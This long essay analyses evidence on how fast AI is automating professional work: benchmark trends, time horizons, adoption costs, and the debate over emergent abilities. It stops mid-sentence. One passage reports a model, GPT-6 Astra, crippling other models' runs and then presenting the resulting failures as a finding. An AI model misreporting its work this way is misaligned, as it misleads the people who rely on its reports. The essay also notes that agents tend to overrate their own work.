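The survey's equation puts success on a typical task at about 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Reaching even 98% by the start of 2028 would require the log-odds of success to rise by about 1.3 a year, three times the measured rate. A 98% success rate on short, self-contained writing assignments would still fall well short of automating all white-collar work.

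The forecasters expect such an acceleration mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues' summary, Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. If progress on office tasks also doubled in speed, the climb from 60% to 90% would take 2.2 years instead of 4.4.

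Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Whether the acceleration will continue is a separate question. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but says a resulting explosion in capabilities is "far from inevitable".

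Davidson thinks much depends on whether researchers run short of computing power for their experiments. A twofold speed-up without such a shortage rules out the strongest versions of that worry, but a shortage could still come later. The MIT researchers also expect a slowdown partly because of limits on computing power, so much of the disagreement about warning time is over whether AI labour can make up for scarce or expensive computing.

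*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges these forecasts using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. Naam estimates from a composite index of test scores that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale by September 2026. OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's was about nine minutes. OpenAI's horizon had also grown far more slowly since June than the forecasts implied.

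The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours looks too high. A 50% horizon of 40 hours with a slope of −1.9 gives an 80% horizon of 7.5 hours. OpenAI's figure would then be 37 times shorter, instead of 133 times. That gap is still very large, and it supports the view that METR's horizons overstate what models do in messy everyday research.

A short 80% horizon is weak evidence of slow progress unless we also know how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about an hour if the slope is −1.9, but almost 120 hours if the slope is −0.5. If real research tasks have a flat curve like the survey's, models could be succeeding on a large share of long tasks despite a very short 80% horizon.

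### Why adoption may come later

Firms don't hand over a task as soon as a model can do it. Thompson and Saccocio (2026) argue in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that the timing depends on the full cost, including the cost of reviewing and correcting the output. In their lab's earlier study of about 1,000 tasks that computer vision might take over, automation was worthwhile at the prices of the time for only 23% of the wages paid for those tasks.

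The main obstacle to adopting computer vision was the fixed cost of building a system, which a bread factory can spread over millions of loaves but a corner bakery can't. General-purpose language models are much cheaper to start using, so businesses should adopt them faster than they adopted computer vision. The expensive step with language models is often getting from usually right to reliably right.

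How reliable a model has to be depends on whether someone can check its work. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours and checking a model's answer takes one. If the person redoes every failed answer from scratch, using the model saves time as long as it succeeds more than 10% of the time. But if nobody can spot the errors, and each one costs 50 times as much as the work is worth, the model has to succeed at least 98% of the time. If the survey's trend continues, models would reach 98% on ten-hour tasks in mid-2033, four years after they reach 90%. On METR's tasks, at the recent pace, going from 90% to 98% would take about 11 months.

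Time savings may also grow more slowly than the horizon. METR's January note points out that a model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work. To estimate these savings, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking answers.

These delays give workers more time, but they could also make the change more abrupt. If many firms are waiting for the same success rate, they will automate little until models reach it, even if models improve gradually. In the survey, ten-hour tasks reach any such threshold only 18 months after six-minute tasks, so work of nearly every length could become worth automating within a short period. Workers would get much less warning from the number of tasks already automated than from the success rates.

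Firms' thresholds will differ because their costs differ, as do their losses when something goes wrong. Thompson expects automation to become worthwhile "task by task and firm by firm", and its effect on pay to depend on which part of a job is automated first. Satellite navigation reduced the expertise taxi drivers needed, and their wages fell. When software took over proofreaders' routine checks, the remaining work required more expertise and paid better.

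## Have scores on professional work risen gradually from one release to the next?

A set of tasks takes about ten years to go from 10% to 90% success at the survey's pace, and a little over two years at METR's recent pace. Other researchers have also tested AI on professional work, with different judges and standards. One of their scores rose roughly in a straight line up to August 2025. Another has risen since then faster than we would expect even from METR's figures.

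### Work compared with a professional's

GDPval is OpenAI's collection of work tasks. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a slide deck or spreadsheet, and takes an expert seven hours on average.

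On the 220 GDPval tasks with published scores, graders from the same occupation rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time, the highest score among seven models. In the MIT survey, the leading models of the same period produced usable work on more than 70% of 90-minute tasks. GDPval's tasks are longer, and matching an experienced professional is harder than producing work that needs no edits.

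Patwardhan and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's models had risen roughly linearly over time, which fits the rising tide reading. However, the four OpenAI models they tested came out on only three dates between May 2024 and August 2025, which makes the results weak evidence of a steady climb. Some of the differences between the models' scores also have little to do with ability. When the researchers added a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and its page layouts, its score rose by five percentage points.

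An average over 44 occupations could also hide faster progress in some of them. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their own test covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity.

The Remote Labor Index uses almost the same standard as GDPval but has very different results. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone, delivered as a 3D model with photorealistic images. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional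 delivered and judge whether a client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own) had an automation rate of 2.5%. In the next table, the figures up to July 2026 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

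| Date | Model | Automation rate | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | −3.7 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | −3.1 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | −2.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | −2.4 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | −1.7 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | −1.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | −0.4 |

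(Early coverage, such as Import AI (2026) in July, gave 16.1% for Fable 5.)

The best score rose by 3.3 log-odds in just over a year. That is roughly 3 log-odds a year, or seven to eight times the survey's 0.411. It is also faster than the rate of 1.9 a year on METR's tasks, which is calculated from a slope of −1.9 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At 3 log-odds a year, success on a group of tasks rises from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half.

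The first score is imprecise because 2.5% of 240 projects is only six. Given chance variation in the first and last scores, the yearly gain could be between about 2.4 and 4.0. Even 2.4 is almost six times the survey's pace.

In log-odds, the best score rose at a rate of about 3 a year in the first eight months and a little under 4 a year in the next four. In percentage points, it rose by 13 in the first period and another 25 in the second. Most of this apparent acceleration during 2026 comes from starting near zero, where even a large gain in log-odds adds few percentage points. For the same reason, it was hard to foresee the later rise from the early scores. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, only matched the 2.5% from launch, and Opus 4.6 got just four more projects right than the first leader had.

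### Why the index rises so much faster than the survey

The low starting point doesn't explain the difference in log-odds, though it does make the percentages look dramatic. If the automation rate had grown at the survey's pace, it would have been below 4% in November 2026.

The survey's trend ends with models from the third quarter of 2025, about when the Remote Labor Index starts. If AI progress in general has sped up since then, repeating the survey with current models would show a faster pace too. Even if the survey's pace doubled, the index would still be rising about four times as fast.

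Tools probably account for much of the rest. The survey's models wrote one short text each, while an agent on the index works on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications. It can click through a program, take a screenshot of the result and try again. Getting better at operating software therefore raises a model's score on the index but can't affect its score on the survey.

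The testers also improved the setup in which the agents worked. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also added a second agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. This helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from the better setup. Employers can use the same setup, so the gain is real, but the change makes the index less useful for comparing one release with the next.

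Scoring whole projects also magnifies small improvements in their parts. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any part is below standard. An automation rate of 2.5% then corresponds to a 69% success rate on each part, and 41.3% corresponds to 92%. The success rate on each part rises by 1.6 log-odds, about half as much as the rate on whole projects. If the survey's assignments are more like single parts, as their length suggests, this effect alone would make the index rise about twice as fast as the survey's scores.

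The strict standard adds to this, because improvements don't count until the work is good enough to pass. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional, partly because of its crude prongs.

Inconsistent scoring in the survey may explain part of the gap, because it makes progress look slower. If a random sixth of the verdicts were wrong, a model's gains would look a third smaller in percentage points. Even GDPval's expert graders agreed only 71% of the time. The index's evaluators rejected nearly everything at first, so few projects can have passed by accident.

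An automated judge can distort a trend far more. The Center for AI Safety built one from a leading AI model and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier agents, which had an automation rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. Relying on the judge would have made a less than twofold increase from one generation to the next look fivefold. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Its main weakness was that it couldn't operate the design software well enough to inspect the files. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

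### Longer work and real use

The Center for AI Safety also compared models' success rates on the index with the times that the professionals recorded for their own projects. Each model's success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer, so the testers decided not to report time horizons.

The index complicates the comparison between the survey and METR. The survey's curve could be flat because of short written answers, lenient scoring or bad estimates of task duration. But the index uses finished products, strict evaluators and recorded times, and its curve is at least as flat, so a curve can be flat without any of those weaknesses.

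The mix of work on the index may be another explanation. Current models can take minutes to finish some digital art or coding projects that take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, both of which a skilled professional can do quickly. As in the survey, this mix can hide a decline within each type of work. Low scores also make a decline hard to detect, since even Fable 5 passed only about 38 projects in July.

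Whatever the cause, the index shows a flat curve and very fast progress. Scores on short and long projects have risen together, as in the rising tide reading, but at a pace that would leave workers much less time than the survey suggests.

Data on real use point to a curve between the survey's and METR's. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations with Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, and a million requests that customers' software sent directly to Claude, all from one week in November 2025. Claude, rather than workers, read each transcript, judged whether the task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. The researchers compared Claude's judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and describe the measures as accurate in direction but not exact.

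For requests from software, the success rate fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If the two groups' typical durations differ by a factor of ten, the slope is about −0.6. From the same 60%, the success rate on the longer tasks would fall to 53% with the survey's slope and to 18% with METR's slope of −1.9.

The fitted line for these requests falls to 50% success for tasks of 3.5 hours. In Claude.ai conversations, success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours if the trend continued beyond most of the data. Appel and colleagues suggest that people in a conversation break a long task into smaller steps and correct Claude along the way. Each record of a software request contained only one request and one response, so the data included no such help.

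These success rates can't show whether models improve gradually. People choose which tasks to give Claude, and if they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, long tasks will look easier than they are. They may also bring harder tasks to a better model, so the success rate could stay the same from one release to the next even though the model has improved. The rate could also rise without a better model, as users gain experience. In its March report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get successful responses.

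### High marks, unfinished work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and the AI failed all of them. The group then gave six models a larger test of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

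The graders used a checklist of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task to a model. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this "still a failed task" in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because they would reject or send back every piece of work if it came from a colleague.

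The missing 35% can matter more than the rest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped other models' answers at so short a length that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, however good the other parts were.

A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models fully met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

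If the tasks and grading stayed comparable between October and November, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's stayed the same. Epoch AI couldn't hand over any of the tasks in either round. November's two leading models scored about the same on Epoch AI's combined measure of test results, so models with similar general scores can differ considerably on actual work.

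Epoch AI now partly automates a simple charting task, which Hong and colleagues removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, its results will keep showing zero finished tasks even as the amount of automated work grows.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a broader test of 122 professional tasks whose results graders can verify, also shows the gap between average scores and finished work. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, averages 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The top six models all pass between 41% and 46%, a difference of about six tasks, so their order could easily change with a different selection of tasks.

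### A faster trend or a single step

A rise in scores over one year can come from faster progress throughout the year or from one exceptional release. A composite index helps distinguish the two because it combines many tests into one number, so the quirks of any single test matter less. Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic maintains its own version.

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR used the company's version, including scores for unreleased models. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

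On METR's chart, the newer trend rises about 29 index points a year, so the older one must have risen about 15. The next table compares a lasting change to the faster pace with a hypothetical single jump of 14 points after six months, where the index rises at the older pace before and after the jump.

| Time since the change | Gain with a faster trend | Gain with a single step |
| --- | --- | --- |
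| 3 months | 7 points | 4 points |
| 6 months | 15 points | 22 points (just after the step) |
| 12 months | 29 points | 29 points |
| 18 months | 44 points | 37 points |
| 24 months | 58 points | 44 points |

A single step and a faster trend produce the same total gain after a year, so only the scores of models released during that year can distinguish them. In the second year, scores would rise by 15 points if there was a single step, or by another 29 if the trend is faster.

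If scores jumped at a single release, it was most likely Mythos, the first of a family of Anthropic models above the earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a jump at Mythos and no other change could explain the data from public models alone. But METR also added unreleased models, and these count against that explanation because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. Adding them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

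*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, a little over two thirds of the speed-up is lasting and the rest was a one-time jump. The chart has too few models since Mythos to show how much of the speed-up came from each.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If it did, progress might fall back to its old pace.

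The speed-up could also partly reflect Anthropic catching up. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once and was close to linear before and after. Anthropic may therefore have gained late from the same training methods, in which case its recent speed-up doesn't suggest that another will follow.

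It is unclear how far these findings apply to professional work, because the index relies mostly on tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on several measures around the first reasoning models, but warns that it may have accelerated less on tasks whose results are harder to check. Naam's comparison with internal research adds to this doubt. The 80% horizons calculated from index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

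The Remote Labor Index allows a more direct check because it has scores for several Opus models. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and scored 4.2%. Less than eight months later, Opus 5.5 scored about 21%. That is a gain of about 2.8 log-odds a year within the Opus family, though some of it comes from the agents' better working conditions. Fable, a larger and newer family, scored about 0.7 log-odds higher than the best Opus model in July and 1.0 higher in November. At the survey's pace, an advantage of that size would take about two years to build. Progress on these projects has therefore come from both a fast trend within Opus and a step between families.

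The change of model family that doubled the success rate on freelance design projects did not produce a similar jump on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. These include tasks in investment banking, law and consulting that take several hours and require agents to use office software. Opus 5 scores 65.8% and Opus 5.5 scores 73.5%, a difference barely larger than its margin of error of about seven points. Fable 5.1 scores 68.6%, below Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5, from another Anthropic model family, has the highest of these scores, 75.5%.

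## Can a smooth average be made of sudden changes on single tasks?

The scores in the previous section and the points on the survey's and METR's curves are all averages over many tasks. An average can rise smoothly even if performance on each task improves only in sudden jumps.

### A thousand switches

Suppose AI fails each of 1,000 equally long tasks every time until a certain date, and completes it every time afterwards. The date differs from task to task, and the dates are spread over many years. On any given day, the average success rate is the share of tasks whose date has passed, so how the average rises over time depends only on how the dates are spread.

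Suppose the dates make the average rise at the survey's pace of 0.411 log-odds a year. The table compares these tasks with 1,000 others that all improve slowly together.

| Year | Tasks that switch: number AI always completes | Tasks that improve slowly: success rate on each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 601 | 60% |
| 2 | 695 | 69% |
| 3 | 774 | 77% |
| 4 | 838 | 84% |
| 5 | 886 | 89% |

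The average is the same in both columns every year, but in the first column about 100 tasks go from certain failure to certain success in the first year and the other 900 don't change. Repeated attempts at the same task would distinguish the two cases, because a task that switches suddenly gives the same result on every attempt in a given year. Each model answered each assignment only once, so the survey can't distinguish them.

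If a task's length has no effect on when it switches from failure to success, the curve of success rate against task length is flat. If tasks switch strictly in order of length, the curve is a vertical drop that moves toward longer tasks over time. Between these extremes, the curve is steeper when the delay for longer tasks is large compared with the spread of switch dates among tasks of the same length.

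On the survey's figures, tasks ten times as long would switch from failure to success only nine months later on average, while the middle 80% of tasks of any one length would take 10.7 years to switch. On METR's figures, with a slope of −1.9 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the longer tasks would switch a year later, and the middle 80% would take 2.3 years. In either case, single tasks could switch overnight. A flat curve therefore means that a task's length is a poor guide to success, but doesn't show how fast AI improves on each task.

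Task duration is a poor predictor in the survey, despite the smooth averages. In the July version, Mertens and colleagues report a pseudo-R² of only 0.005.

But a low pseudo-R² doesn't show that single tasks change suddenly from failing to passing. If every answer had a 60% chance of passing, whatever the task, duration wouldn't predict success and the pseudo-R² would also be low. The researchers point out that inconsistent scoring lowers it too.

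### Who gets surprised

Mertens and colleagues argue that a rising tide makes individual workers "less likely to be blindsided by AI". Their evidence is averaged over hundreds or thousands of tasks, but each worker does only a few of them.

In the survey, newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, so there is little sign of whole fields changing suddenly. A single task, or a few related tasks within one occupation, could still change suddenly without visibly affecting these averages.

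How much this matters depends on the job. If someone has 20 equally important tasks that switch independently at the pace in the table, AI would become able to do about two more of them each year, and the job would change gradually. Someone who spends most of the week on one task might see no progress for years and then find that a new release can do it. This person could still use the rising average to estimate the chance of a switch, but not to predict its date. For example, when AI can do 60% of tasks, it will become able to do about 23% of the rest within a year.

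Most of the survey's failed answers were still useful drafts, so there is some reason to think that single tasks improve more gradually than this. But workers who notice that AI is getting close to passing might not know how soon it will pass, because moving from a score of 6 to the passing score of 7 can take one release or several.

### Six tasks, two releases

METR gives examples of sudden change on single tasks in its March 2026 note. It lists the public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once, with the results for its successor, Opus 4.6.

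| Task | Collection | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which does worse | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| NanoGPT chat training | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Rust programming contests | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Fix embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

Between these two releases, METR's 50% time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes. With a slope of −1.9, this increase raises the average success rate by at most 18 percentage points at any task length. Five of the six tasks in the table gained between 50 and 100 points, and the other gained nothing.

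METR usually runs each task eight times, which is too few to show that a task was impossible before. Eight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, and eight successes with a rate as low as 69%. Even so, an observed change from 0% to 100% is far too large to be due to chance.

METR uses the table to illustrate how much a few tasks can change a model's time horizon. Four of the five tasks that improved come from RE-Bench and require the model to optimise something, which Opus 4.6 does particularly well in general. These tasks therefore seem to have improved together because they are alike, and a test with more of them would have shown a larger jump. Because scoring is pass-or-fail, a modest gain in the underlying result may also have been enough to move several tasks past the pass mark.

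The table can't show negative flips, in which a newer release fails a task that its predecessor solved, because it leaves out the 28 public tasks that Opus 4.5 completed every time. Only those tasks could show a complete reversal. An average can't show negative flips either. If an older model solves 60 of 100 tasks and a newer one solves 70, the newer model may have gained ten tasks and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 15. A firm that had already handed those 15 tasks to the older model would be worse off with the newer one.

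Finding negative flips takes several runs of both releases on the same tasks. If both releases had a 60% chance of success on every task and each ran once, 24% of the tasks would look like negative flips by luck alone.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about earlier language models, but they compared models of different sizes rather than successive releases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. GPT-3's score on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, stayed near zero while the computing power used for training grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The score of another model family, LaMDA, made the same jump at 68 billion parameters.

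Such jumps are hard to foresee. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later scored clearly above chance. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have expected no progress.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer that counts only if all five digits are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability *p* then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5, so errors compound as they do over the steps of a long task.

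| Digits right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Improving accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% raises the share of right answers by 14 points, while a similar gain from 80% to 99% raises it by 62 points. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 3% of sums right will, more often than not, get none right on a test of 20, so it looks incapable.

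Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump in arithmetic became a steady improvement. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model's top choice among several options is correct.

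Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching can make small gains look like a jump, but they considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model picks a single answer. Those answers, however, are also scored as simply right or wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives the right option, those jumps disappeared too.

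Other scientists told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that this didn't fully rule out emergence, and later studies found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions throughout their training. Scores began to improve only once the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, had fallen below a certain level. The threshold was the same with the Brier score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, including the length of the models' words.

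The count also depended on how a jump was defined. Part of Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of BIG-Bench used an "emergence score" that compares a model family's total improvement with its typical improvement from one size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is 8.5, far below the threshold of 100, although most people would call the last step a jump.

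The scoring argument is a strong explanation of how jumps arise, but the jumps still matter in practice. A restaurant needs every digit of a bill to be right, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for its purposes. Partial credit is useful for predicting when the bills will start coming out right. For office work, the survey's scores below 7 could serve the same purpose if researchers reported how they change from one release to the next.

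### Separate skills behind a smooth total

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain how sudden gains on particular skills could coexist with a smooth overall trend. They proposed that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that models learn the most frequently used skills first. If the *k*-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1), then after a model has learned *n* skills,

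remaining avoidable loss ∝ *n*^−α

This total falls smoothly even though each skill is learned suddenly, because there are many skills and the ones learned later come up less often.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether a different set of three digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd or an even number. The most common subtask came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. As in the example of the thousand switches, the networks' total error fell smoothly with more training data, but they learned almost nothing about an individual subtask until they had a certain amount of data, and then learned it suddenly.

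The pattern was less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues examined word-by-word predictions from models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Some words became predictable at one particular model size, but predictions of most words improved at several sizes. The researchers propose that most predictions draw on several skills. They acknowledge that a simpler account, in which models learn gradually and there are no separate skills, might fit just as well.

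A long professional task draws on many skills too. If each missing skill makes the result a little worse, performance improves gradually as models learn them. But if a client rejects work when any skill is missing, models go from failing the task to passing it when they learn the last one. Sudden change is therefore more likely under a strict standard, such as METR's, than where partly finished work still has value.

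Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden learning within single training runs. They grouped examples on which a model improved at the same time, and also separated the improvements by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, separating by direction revealed when the model learned to carry a digit, which was not visible in the ordinary loss curves. They argue that such breakthroughs happen throughout training and that averaging hides most of them.

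How much warning we get of these breakthroughs depends on the order in which models learn skills. Michaud and colleagues assumed that skills are independent, so only a skill's frequency determines when it is learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) instead proposes a "domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, and finds that it fits some published scaling results better. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If so, progress on the parts of a job would be an early sign of progress on the whole job.

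### Luck in training

Chance can also turn gradual progress into a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data.

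At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between. As size increased, the share of models in the successful group and the average score both grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they see a single draw from each of these distributions. Depending on the random seed, the same task could show a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough. The split also appeared with a continuous score, so the jumps weren't just an effect of the pass mark. But the skill didn't appear at one fixed size, which counts against treating emergence as a threshold that every model crosses at the same point.

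The team found a similar split in a real language model. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset part of each copy, and trained them further. Multiple-choice exam questions made up a tenth of the training material. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others did at least as well as guessing. With more exam questions or a larger model, all the copies learned the format.

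These experiments also show how a larger model can, by chance alone, lack a skill that a smaller one had (a negative flip). Results for a single seed sometimes fell as the models grew. On a counting task, even average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because fewer models learned the skill, although those that did learn it kept improving.

It is unclear how far this applies to commercial releases, because nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times, and successive releases differ in their data and training methods as well as their seeds. Zhao and colleagues also found that most training runs succeed at larger model sizes, so luck may matter mainly for skills at the limit of what a model can learn.

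### How big is a jump?

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that nobody can measure the size of a jump in AI capability, because no scale measures capability in equal units. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but equal gains in a test score or time horizon need not be equal gains in capability.

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much larger on one scale than on another. The time horizon grew by 426 minutes, after all earlier AI progress had brought it to 293 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one release would have added more than all earlier progress combined. But Lewis also calculates that each time the horizon doubles, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes rises by about six percentage points. On that scale, the same step is a gain of about eight points.

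Lewis suspects that part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 has a similar cause. METR's shortest tasks probably separate strong models from weak ones less sharply than its longer tasks do. Steady progress would then appear to speed up once models had mastered the short tasks. Epoch AI's index may have the same problem, because tests released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and it is also consistent with a real speed-up.

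The objection also applies to the thousand switches. If one release completes 600 of the tasks and the next completes 700, the second is better, but the gap of 100 depends on which tasks the test contains. If the designers had included more tasks that were too hard for the first release but not for the second, the same two releases might have been 400 tasks apart. A smooth average can therefore come from an even spread of task difficulty as well as from steady progress.

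This is less of a problem for the survey than for tests that developers build around the limits of current models. The survey's tasks come from a catalogue of what workers do, so a ten-point gain means that AI can produce usable text for another tenth of those assignments. Lewis recommends asking specific questions of this kind instead of questions about general capability. There may be no answer to whether AI as a whole jumped in February 2026, but success on METR's symbolic regression task did go from 0% to 83%.

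Even on a single task, how much a gain matters depends on how the model is used. Increases in success rate from 50% to 60% and from 89% to 99% are both ten percentage points, but the second is six times as large in log-odds. The two gains save about the same amount of work if someone checks all the answers, but only the second is likely to make the model worth using if nobody can check them.

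## How much does one release vary behind its average score?

Suppose two models each have a 60% success rate on the same 100 tasks. Model C always solves the same 60 tasks and never solves the other 40. Model D has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If we pick a task at random and run it eight times, the chance of eight successes is 60% for Model C but only 1.7% (0.6^8) for Model D.

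Two measures distinguish these models. If *p* is a model's success rate on one particular task, then

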